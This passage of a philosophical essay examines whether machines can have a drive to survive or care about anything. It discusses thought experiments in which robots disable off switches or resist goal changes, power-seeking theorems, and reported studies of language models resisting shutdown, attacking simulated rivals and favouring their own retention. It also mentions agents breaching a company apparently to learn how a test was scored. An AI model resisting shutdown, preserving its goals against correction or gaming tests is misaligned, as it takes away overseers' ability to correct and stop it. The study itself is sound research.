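The constitutive claim is consistent with either answer. If a simulated energy level puts nothing at stake, these agents don't maintain themselves in the relevant sense, and the claim correctly implies that they don't care. If it does put something at stake, they may meet at least part of the claim's condition, but the claim doesn't imply that meeting the condition is enough for caring. The second answer would make it harder to exclude ordinary software, because a programmer could then give a program something to lose by adding a few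 lines that disable it when a number gets too low.

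## A machine with a fixed goal and an off switch

The designers of the agents in the previous section mostly gave them a need, such as a simulated hunger, and watched what they did to meet it. The instrumental claim is that even a system whose goal has nothing to do with survival, such as winning at chess, has reason to keep itself going. If this is right, a machine could protect itself even though nobody gave it any needs.

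### The chess robot and the coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of the argument. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing, which is a very bad outcome by the standard of that goal, so the robot will act to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless they are explicitly counteracted.

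Besides guarding its plug, the chess robot might strengthen its body, store its data in several places and check that data for errors, as Omohundro (2013) predicts in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it will have reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, gives a similar example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. A robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Russell stresses that nobody has to build in self-preservation, since it follows from the goal.

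These arguments assume only that the robot chooses whatever is most likely to achieve its goal, not that it cares about chess or coffee. So if we saw a robot defend its off switch, we couldn't infer that anything mattered to it or that its goals came from self-maintenance. A coffee robot that learned to replace its own worn parts would do so because it already had the goal of making coffee.

### When survival is worth the cost

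Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and an undelivered one is worth 0. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. It can rule this out by locking the kitchen door, but the delay reduces the value by 0.05. If it leaves the door unlocked, its expected value is 0.8. If it locks the door, it gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so it should lock the door.

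Now suppose that if someone switches off the first robot, a second will take over and finish the job with probability 0.9. Accepting the risk is then worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and the first robot should leave the door alone.

| Chance that another robot finishes the job | Accept the risk | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In general, the robot should protect itself only if

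chance of a switch-off × chance that nobody else finishes × value of the goal > cost of prevention

With these numbers, the two options are equally good when the second robot's chance of finishing is 0.75, and survival isn't worth the delay when the chance is higher.

The robot's reason to survive therefore depends on its goal, the alternatives and the drawbacks of protecting itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an extreme case in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger can take control. Omohundro accepts that losing one copy of a system matters less when there are many. But he expects that copies will usually protect themselves anyway, because each will be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. In the table, this would be like the first robot estimating the second robot's chance at 0.6 and locking the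 door after all.

The formula also covers exceptions to the instrumental claim, such as the father on the sinking ferry, because he would not get what he wants if he kept the life jacket.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Russell argue from examples, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, try to prove a general result about goals. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. In this model, the world is always in one of a fixed number of states, the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and each state brings a certain reward.

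Suppose a robot in a hallway can switch itself off, go into the kitchen or go into the library, and its choice is permanent. The three outcomes bring rewards of 3, 2 and 1 at every step, but we don't know which outcome brings which reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Switching off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If there were 99 rooms instead of two, switching off would be best in only 1 per cent of the assignments.

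The theorem about shutdown generalises this count. Among all the ways to shuffle any assignment of rewards, at least as many favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up "off". The theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game *Pac-Man*, ignoring the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game can only stay on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most assignments of reward therefore favour staying alive.

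They also prove that states with more options usually give an agent more power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in one state gets 1/2 per step on average, while one that can choose the better of two states gets 2/3.

The proofs cover only agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. The paper also warns that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2022 theorem that covers many agents that don't choose perfectly, and a 2023 argument that an agent trained to have a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes that these results describe tendencies across many possible goals and don't establish what any particular agent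 will do. Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't generally aim at their reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's language models treat shutdown as a loss.

### Problems with counting goals

The theorem depends on treating "off" as a single state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with an imaginary place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave or affect anything outside, but it can move among many states, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. Suppose we replace the hallway robot's off switch with a Dreamland of ten states. With the kitchen and the library, the robot now has twelve places to end up, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten-twelfths of the assignments. By the same reasoning, most robots would enter Dreamland and stay there.

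If that is true, Thorstad says, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, because a clever system would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike, then counting states doesn't predict what the system will do. The second answer seems right, so we need to know which differences between states matter to the agent. The coffee example suggests the same thing. A robot that is off has achieved its goal if its coffee arrives but not if the coffee goes cold, and a model with only one "off" state can't represent that difference.

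Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values shows what it might easily have valued. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became someone who enjoys robbing old women. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage an agent to seek power in harmful ways.

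In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random, but finds that they are no more likely to favour its survival than its shutdown. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to every way the whole world could turn out. If one button leads to a world where Sia is running and another to a world where she is off, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

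Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards choices that give her more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues prove. But he also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and the two biases can conflict. For example, staying on might let Sia follow many more plans, each with a less certain result. Gallow says in an online discussion of a draft that he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

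He also distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what it is rational for the agent to pursue, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, survival may be useful to Sia even if it isn't rational for her to do what survival requires. The same distinction applies to the coffee robot. If locking the door lowered the robot's score by 0.3 instead of 0.05, the robot would get 0.7 by locking it and 0.8 by leaving it open.

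These criticisms don't refute Russell's example, because nobody picked the coffee robot's goal at random. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that hoarding resources would delay the delivery. That gives her a good reason not to hoard, but she still has to be running to deliver the milk, unless someone else will do it.

### The off-switch game

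Russell thinks we can remove the incentive to disable the off switch by making the machine uncertain about its goal. It should aim to give people what they want, without ever being completely sure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this idea with one robot and one person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot is about to make coffee for a woman who may be giving up caffeine. It estimates a 0.6 chance that the coffee is worth 1 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −1. If the robot waits, she will let it continue only if she wants the coffee.

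| The robot's choice | She wants coffee (0.6) | She doesn't (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Waiting is best for the robot because the person at the switch has information it lacks and can stop it from doing something that would be a mistake by its own standard.

The result fails if the robot is certain what she wants. If it is sure, rightly or wrongly, that she wants coffee, then acting and waiting are both worth 1, and the slightest delay makes it ignore the switch.

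It can also fail if the woman makes mistakes. If she presses the wrong button with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot watches her for a month and becomes 95 per cent sure that she wants coffee, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting 0.95 − e, so it should wait only if she errs less than 5 per cent of the time. The robot can tolerate less error as it becomes surer of what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person first tells the robot what she prefers. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain.

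The game also assumes that the robot aims at what the woman wants. If its goal is simply to deliver coffee, learning that she has given up caffeine gives it no reason to stop. So uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let itself be switched off only if its designers have already given it the right sort of goal, which may be the hardest part.

### Keeping the goal

A machine and its goal can each survive without the other. Omohundro argues that systems will usually protect their goals as well as themselves. The chess robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

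Protecting the goal and protecting the machine sometimes require opposite actions. If the chess robot must either spend half its time on checkers or go to the scrapyard, it should accept the checkers, because it can then still play chess the other half of the time. Omohundro similarly expects defeated military systems to accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones. But if an arsonist is about to reprogram a book-loving robot to burn books, the robot might serve its current goal better by destroying itself.

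Gallow agrees that random desires produce some bias towards keeping those desires. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. They argue that she never fails to do what her goal requires while she has it, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

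One critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

The reply seems right for goals like Marian's, which concern how the world turns out. The woman who left her house to a lifeboat charity also judged the future by what she wanted when she made her will, though she would want nothing by the time the charity received the house. Ronya's goal may be different. If she only wants cake to satisfy whatever appetite she has at the time, losing the appetite is no loss to her. In Frankfurt's terms, she wants cake but doesn't care about it. If he is right, something that cares about its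 goal will try to keep it, and not only because keeping it is useful.

### Goals with a target range

Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that the trouble comes from goals without limits. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more time and metal. Pihlakas wants AI systems to have several setpoints, as living things do, and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from each. A system told to make 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then sit idle. He thinks such a system would also accept shutdown and new instructions more readily.

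Limiting the goal reduces what the system can gain by surviving. Having several goals also gives it more to lose by resisting shutdown, if one of them is to avoid harming people. But a system with a limited goal still has a reason to survive until the job is done. The coffee robot's goal was only one cup, and it still did better by locking the door.

Other goals are never completed. Suppose a robot keeps a greenhouse at 20 °C, and its penalty for each hour is the square of the number of degrees the temperature is from 20. If someone switches the robot off, the temperature falls by 1 degree an hour. Preventing the switch-off adds a penalty of 5.

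| Hours the robot looks ahead | Penalty if someone switches it off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 |
| 10 | 385 |

The robot should allow the switch-off if it plans one hour ahead and prevent it if it plans three hours ahead. It must stay on to keep the greenhouse within its temperature range, unless a second heater can take over. Pihlakas recognises that some needs return every day and lists them among the open problems. He also says that a system whose targets may change has little reason to plan far ahead. In the greenhouse, though, planning only a short time ahead would make the robot bad at preparing for a cold night as well as easy to switch off.

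Changing the target raises the problem of goal preservation again. If the owner wants to lower the setpoint to 15, a robot that judges the future by its present setpoint expects a penalty of 25 an hour and has reason to resist. Its designers could make it judge each hour by the setpoint in force at the time, but then the robot would have reason to change the setpoint to match the greenhouse's current temperature. Pihlakas says that a system should neither resist such changes nor cause them, and that the details still need working out and testing.

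Like a thermostat, the greenhouse robot keeps a variable within a range without maintaining itself. Homeostatic goals therefore don't meet the constitutive claim's requirement of self-maintenance, even when they give a machine a reason to stay on.

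## Language-model agents that face shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have run tests on real language models that resemble the coffee-robot thought experiment. They give a model a task, announce that a shutdown is coming, and count how often the model allows it. Some models often prevent the shutdown, which people have taken as a sign of a survival drive. A model might also resist because someone told it to finish its task.

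### What keeps a language model running

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It stores what it has learned in a very long list of numbers called weights. A language-model agent combines a model with ordinary software that passes messages to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Companies run these agents in data centres, where people and other machines maintain the hardware, and an agent does none of this maintenance unless someone assigns it.

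Weights are also easy to copy, and a company can use the same ones for thousands of conversations at once. A conversation normally doesn't change them, so the model is no more precarious than a chess program on a disk. If a user closes the window halfway through a sentence, the weights stay the same, and the conversation can resume a year later from a saved transcript.

It is unclear what a language model would be preserving if it tried to preserve itself. It might be the weights, the running instance (the process that handles one conversation) or the character the model portrays, such as a polite assistant with a name.

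| Event | Weights | Running instance | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation ends | Unchanged | Ends | Continues in other conversations |
| A user asks the model to play a pirate | Unchanged | Continues | Gives way to the pirate |
| The company deletes every copy of the weights | Gone | Ends | Continues only if another model can portray it |

A shutdown usually ends only the running instance. An agent that wanted its weights to survive would have no reason to object to this, and one that wanted its character to survive might welcome a better model that could portray that character. People rarely have to distinguish these things, because a person's body, thoughts and personality normally end together.

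### The argument that language models are not agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They set three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it has standards of its own, which come from what it needs in order to continue.
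- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and adjusts them to meet those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. A hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care, but the care is not the patient's own action.

On this account, a language model lacks individuality because people maintain it and because it is hard to say which part would be the individual. The hardware works the same way whatever it is calculating. The model lacks normativity because it won't fall apart if it does nothing, and because people chose the standard of success used in its training. Barandiaran and Almendros cite as evidence that a model often fails to notice a mistake until someone asks about it, though this example is dated because newer models often correct themselves unprompted. They think language models partly meet the third condition. A chatbot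 waits for a prompt, but software that feeds a model's plans and notes back into it gives it some influence over what it does next.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a "library-that-talks". Its text has the structure of purposeful writing because purposeful people wrote the text it learned from.

The point about externally chosen standards has the same weakness as Jaeger's argument about imposed goals, because a goal can come from outside and still become one's own. The rest of the argument assumes something close to the constitutive claim, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that claim. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents on a rival theory that identifies the mind with drawing inferences from representations of the world.

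They also allow that agency can be grounded in a self-sustaining network of habits as well as in metabolism. An agent that kept lasting notes on its own conduct, and whose habits strengthened one another through those notes, might come closer to meeting their conditions, even if people still maintained its servers.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. If a model prevents the shutdown, there are at least four possible explanations:

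- **Survival for its own sake:** the model values staying in existence whatever its task is.
- **Survival for the task:** it aims to finish the problems and can't do so if it is off.
- **Imitation:** it continues the scene as people or fictional machines in its training text would.
- **Misread instructions:** it takes the shutdown as an obstacle that it is supposed to overcome.

Palisade first reported that OpenAI's o3 model frequently prevented the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed in advance to comply. Palisade's later paper covered thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate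 fell to 67 per cent when the instruction was said to apply even if the shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when it took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The rates are consistent with models trying to survive in order to finish the task, but also with models misreading their instructions. If the models valued survival for its own sake, they valued it so little that a sentence or two of instructions could nearly always outweigh it. Grok 4's 67 per cent rate is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because its instructions covered this conflict. But Thorstad points out that resistance to clear instructions came largely from this one model, and that the experiment used only one kind of task, in which resisting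 did no significant harm.

Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that it showed some resistance, but gives no rate.

### Whether the instructions were unclear

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied immediately |
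|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after they wipe it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted any other action as a failure, even a brief look around before complying, while Palisade counted only successful interference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs of each.

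The last row is good evidence against the explanation that models resist shutdown because they value survival for its own sake. A model that did would have as much to lose after the task as during it. The result fits both the explanation that models resist shutdown to finish the task and the explanation that they misread their instructions, because finishing the task removes the conflict in both cases.

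Gemini's written reasoning also supports both explanations. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. A model that interprets the message this way may be trying to do what its user wants.

Gemini may not have believed the threat to wipe and replace it, which limits what that result shows. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain and that resistance might return under other conditions. In its researchers' own test, Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than the ones the researchers wrote.

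One reader of Google DeepMind's post objects that the models may recognize that staying on would help, but give more weight to an explicit order. If the coffee robot did the same, it would still have a reason to stay on, but not a strong enough one to disobey by locking the kitchen door.

Another commenter replies that a model could produce these results just by reasoning that this shutdown would stop it from finishing this task. It wouldn't need a general tendency, left over from training, to preserve itself whatever the task. The first reader sees no real difference, since a cleverer model would notice that the same reasoning applies to almost every task. The first reader may be right, but a model can notice a reason without acting on it, so we still need to test how widely each model acts on this one. Palisade's researchers also think the resistance came largely from a drive to complete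 the task, and they never claimed to have found a general survival drive.

### A simulated world with scarce food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a world like *Sugarscape*, a simulation of creatures competing for food on a grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and they died when they ran out. The prompt included these rules and a list of possible actions, such as sharing energy and killing other agents to take theirs, but no instruction to survive. Unlike the agents that learned to regulate a simulated hunger, these agents had no training in this world, so their behavior came from what the models had already learned.

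In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Flash's to zero, while Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. All of these figures are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the added sentence and in one trial with it.

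In a second test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models went for it every time. When the path crossed a poison zone that would kill them, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent in four models but stayed at 100 per cent in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing, which reflects our evolutionary history. The effect of the extra sentence fits imitation better than survival for its own sake, because the energy was simulated either way, but the sentence changed the kind of story the agent was continuing.

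Another problem with the poison test is that refusing to enter the poison may have been the sensible way to pursue the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. Even the agents that always complied made only about half as much progress as on the safe path, perhaps because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. Agents may also have refused because they misread the instructions, which didn't say whether the treasure was worth dying for. A better test would let an agent deliver the treasure before the poison took effect.

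Other work also suggests that text alone can produce this kind of behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on sample replies that argued against shutdown or replacement, for example because unfinished work would be lost. They then tested the models in 36 new scenarios. In one, a judge found clear arguments for self-preservation but no refusal or deception. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The California researchers suggest that the models may be copying how people protect loved ones and even strangers. If that is right, imitation can produce concern for others as readily as self-defence.

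Characters in a novel don't care about anything, even though their concerns come from people with a history of self-maintenance. This counts against one possible defense of the developmental claim, which is that models inherit that history through text when they learn concern from people.

### Tests on newer models

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. They gave each model 1,000 cases twice, once in the role of the system already in use and once in the role of the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. They counted a case as biased if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system and switching when it played the new one.

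Most models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Letting a model reason before answering generally reduced the bias. Presenting the replacement as a continuation of the model also reduced it, while presenting the two systems as competitors increased it.

This is weak evidence of a wish to survive. A barrister who argues for whichever client hired her would also count as biased every time. Each model also used the same weights to speak for both systems, so the models can't have been protecting their weights. If they were protecting anything, it was the character the prompt gave them. Asking a model to speak for a system it isn't playing would show how much of the bias comes from ordinary advocacy.

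In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested seven recent models in a more realistic setting (*ShutdownMod*). They inserted requests to stop into records of programming work and asked each model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

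The next table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the most resistance. The last column comes from runs without a signature check. In these runs, the researchers hid a fake request in a file or other data the model was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
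|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't check and none of those it could. This looks like caution about who gave the order, since a model that wanted to survive would have no reason to stop just because the order was genuine. Doubt about the request was also the most common reason models gave on these tasks, appearing in 38.6 per cent of failures.

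But doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain every failure. In tests based on real programmers' conversations, the model had already confirmed that it was genuine in 60.8 per cent of failures. The most common stated reason in these tests, at 25.8 per cent, was that the task came first. The published list of reasons has no separate entry for survival, though such answers could fall under "other". Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish a model's real motive.

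Models resisted least when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the idea that models resist shutdown in order to finish the task, because there was nothing left to finish. But that message also didn't tell the model to terminate, so a model that valued survival for its own sake would have had less to resist.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

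*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence as weakly positive. It concludes that the studies don't yet show whether models pursue survival as a means to a goal or follow simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. In one of the studies, which tested 16 models in invented crises, models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves.

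Researchers could make more progress by changing one feature of a test at a time. The explanations predict different results.

| Change to the test | Survival for its own sake | Survival for the task | Imitation | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Depends on the story | Complies |
| Another agent will finish the task | Resists | Complies | Depends on the story | May resist |
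| Shutdown clearly takes priority | Resists unless obedience matters more | Resists unless obedience matters more | May resist | Complies |
| Neutral words replace talk of death, with the same consequences | Resists | Resists | Resists less | No change |

Having another agent finish the task would be especially useful, because it could show whether a model resists shutdown to get the task done or because it misread its instructions. A model that resisted only to get the maths problems solved could leave them to the other agent, while one that took getting past the shutdown to be part of its instructions might still resist. To test for imitation, researchers would need to keep the consequences fixed and vary only the story.

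All these comparisons work better if the model doesn't realise it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to identify tests as tests when they were based on real programmers' conversations than when they were based on benchmarks.

Clear evidence that a model avoids shutdown in order to complete its task would support the reasoning behind the instrumental claim. It would not refute the constitutive claim unless we had separate reasons to think the model cared.

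### Whether capable agents need a self

Most of this evidence fits Sahil's prediction that self-protection in AI will lag behind other abilities. The models defended their tasks more clearly than they defended themselves, and the most dramatic behaviour came in scenarios that strongly encouraged it. *What, if not agency?* describes a future AI that can play "a caricature of self-defense" without really trying, which fairly describes some of the agents in the simulated world.

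METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had worked together persistently, apparently to find out how a test was scored. Survival doesn't seem to have been their goal. This suggests that agents can be formidable without much concern for themselves, but it doesn't show how well these agents would have protected themselves if they had tried.

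Some writers hold the opposite view, that robust agency requires an actively maintained self. They argue that an agent in a changing and often hostile world can't rely on what it has memorised. It has to decide what is worth thinking about, and since thinking uses resources, there must be a self that spends them and weighs their use against the benefits. The agent also has to keep learning, and what it learns must fit together around something stable or its behaviour will become incoherent. Agents that fail at this won't last long against competitors. On this view, today's language models have only a fragile self, which they will need to strengthen as they become more capable.

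The argument is plausible as a case for stability. An agent would be bad at long projects if it forgot its goal every hour or if any stranger could talk it out of that goal. But keeping a goal and a memory intact is self-stabilisation, which doesn't require self-maintenance.

The point about costs is less convincing. A chess program with ten minutes on its clock must also decide which moves to spend more time on, and it has no self that would suffer from a bad decision. Similarly, a company could give an agent a fixed computing budget. The agent would have to spend it carefully, but the company would bear the loss if it didn't.

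## Proposals to build machines that can die

If an agent wastes its computing budget, the company that owns it bears the loss. Some researchers want to build machines that would bear such losses themselves, because they think this could make the machines care about what they do.

In the best-known proposal, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio complain that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They want an intelligent machine to have the goal of preserving itself, as living things do. On their account, feelings reflect the condition of a living body, as hunger reflects a lack of food, and a machine would need some equivalent.

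Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot does not need feelings as long as people keep its wires connected and its temperature comfortable. A metal robot can also keep working after most small injuries. Man and Damasio therefore propose soft bodies that are easier to damage. The website Nerdist quotes their example of an electronic skin with droplets of liquid metal in a stretchy base. A tear changes how well the damaged area conducts electricity, so the robot can detect the tear and start a repair. Neural networks would learn to connect what the robot sees and hears with what happens to its body. A robot that had torn its skin on a bramble might then learn to avoid brambles without being programmed to.

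*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) suggests that some of this exists already. It likens a low battery to hunger and says that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, restores its homeostasis by returning to its charger. But a Roomba that runs out of power is usually fine once someone carries it to the charger, whereas Man and Damasio's robot could suffer lasting damage. Even so, losing its body might do that robot very little harm if its owner could copy its software into a new one.

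### What researchers have built since

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a simple version of the idea without a body. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and made its learning rate, which determines how much it changes its connections after each example, depend on the digits it saw. The rate started at 0.005. Once every 100 images, the network could either "ingest" a digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit it classified as 5 or higher raised the rate by 0.0005, and ingesting a lower one reduced it by the same amount. The network tried both choices on a copy of itself, using the last 100 images, and ingested the digit only if that made the copy more accurate.

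The team then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of 0 might be labelled 9, for example. Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the one that regulated itself. With a swap every 100 images, the fixed-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can help a learner adapt. But they compared their network only with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and one whose rate changed at random. A network that tried a higher and a lower rate every 100 images, and kept the best, would presumably adapt at least as well without depending on the digits. So the benefit may come from adjusting the learning rate rather than from vulnerability. Their network also can't die, because even if ten downward steps brought its learning rate to zero, it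 could start learning again the next time it recognised a 7.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) lists Ashby's homeostat and Xenobots among existing mortal computers. But a homeostat could be left switched off for years, and a Xenobot can die only because biologists made it from living frog cells.

### Self-concern

In *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022), the philosopher Matthew Sims asks what a machine would need in order to have any concern for itself. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states in which it can keep maintaining itself. A system can have self-concern without being aware of itself. Sims imagines a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to stop them damaging it. In his view, this machine lacks basic intelligence even though it does its designers' task very well.

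Sims sets three conditions for self-concern, which he considers necessary but not sufficient. One is that the system must control its own energy traffic, by finding energy and using it to make and repair its parts. Self-replicating robots didn't meet this condition when he was writing, because they built their copies from materials that people supplied.

The system also needs a boundary that carries information about both the world and itself. When a woman presses her finger against a thorn, the dent in her skin reflects both the sharpness of the thorn and the strain on the skin. If the skin is slow to spring back, it may be damaged. Soft robots could use similar information, and engineers have already put strain-sensing fibres into self-healing soft materials.

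Finally, the parts must share the fate of the whole, so that parts and whole help maintain each other. If all the cells in a body began competing for resources, each might look after itself, but Sims thinks the body as a whole would no longer have self-concern. Dennett, by contrast, suspected that brains can care because their neurons compete.

Sims is hopeful about robots that run on bacteria. The bacteria live in a fuel cell, where they digest substances such as glucose and release electrons that power the robot. If the robot keeps moving to places where the bacteria can feed, it keeps itself and the bacteria going. Sims suggests that the bacteria's self-concern might give rise to self-concern in the whole machine. But people still have to replace the robot's motors, so the robot and bacteria together only partly meet his energy condition.

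Sims also considers the objection that an elaborately planned suicide can be intelligent. He replies that intelligent behaviour need only be of a kind that could serve survival, even if it doesn't on that occasion. This may save his account of intelligence, but it leaves only a loose connection between survival and what someone cares about. The father on the sinking ferry cared about his daughter, even though he could have used the same quick thinking to save himself.

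### From mortality to care

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* tries to derive concern for others from an agent's own vulnerability. Leonardo Christov-Moore, Arthur Juliani and colleagues including Damasio and Kiefer released it in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They borrow terms from Heidegger and Nietzsche.

1. An embodied agent is part of its world, so events can change its sensors, its limbs and the way it chooses actions.
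2. Some states are terminal, which means that the agent can never leave them. Death is one.
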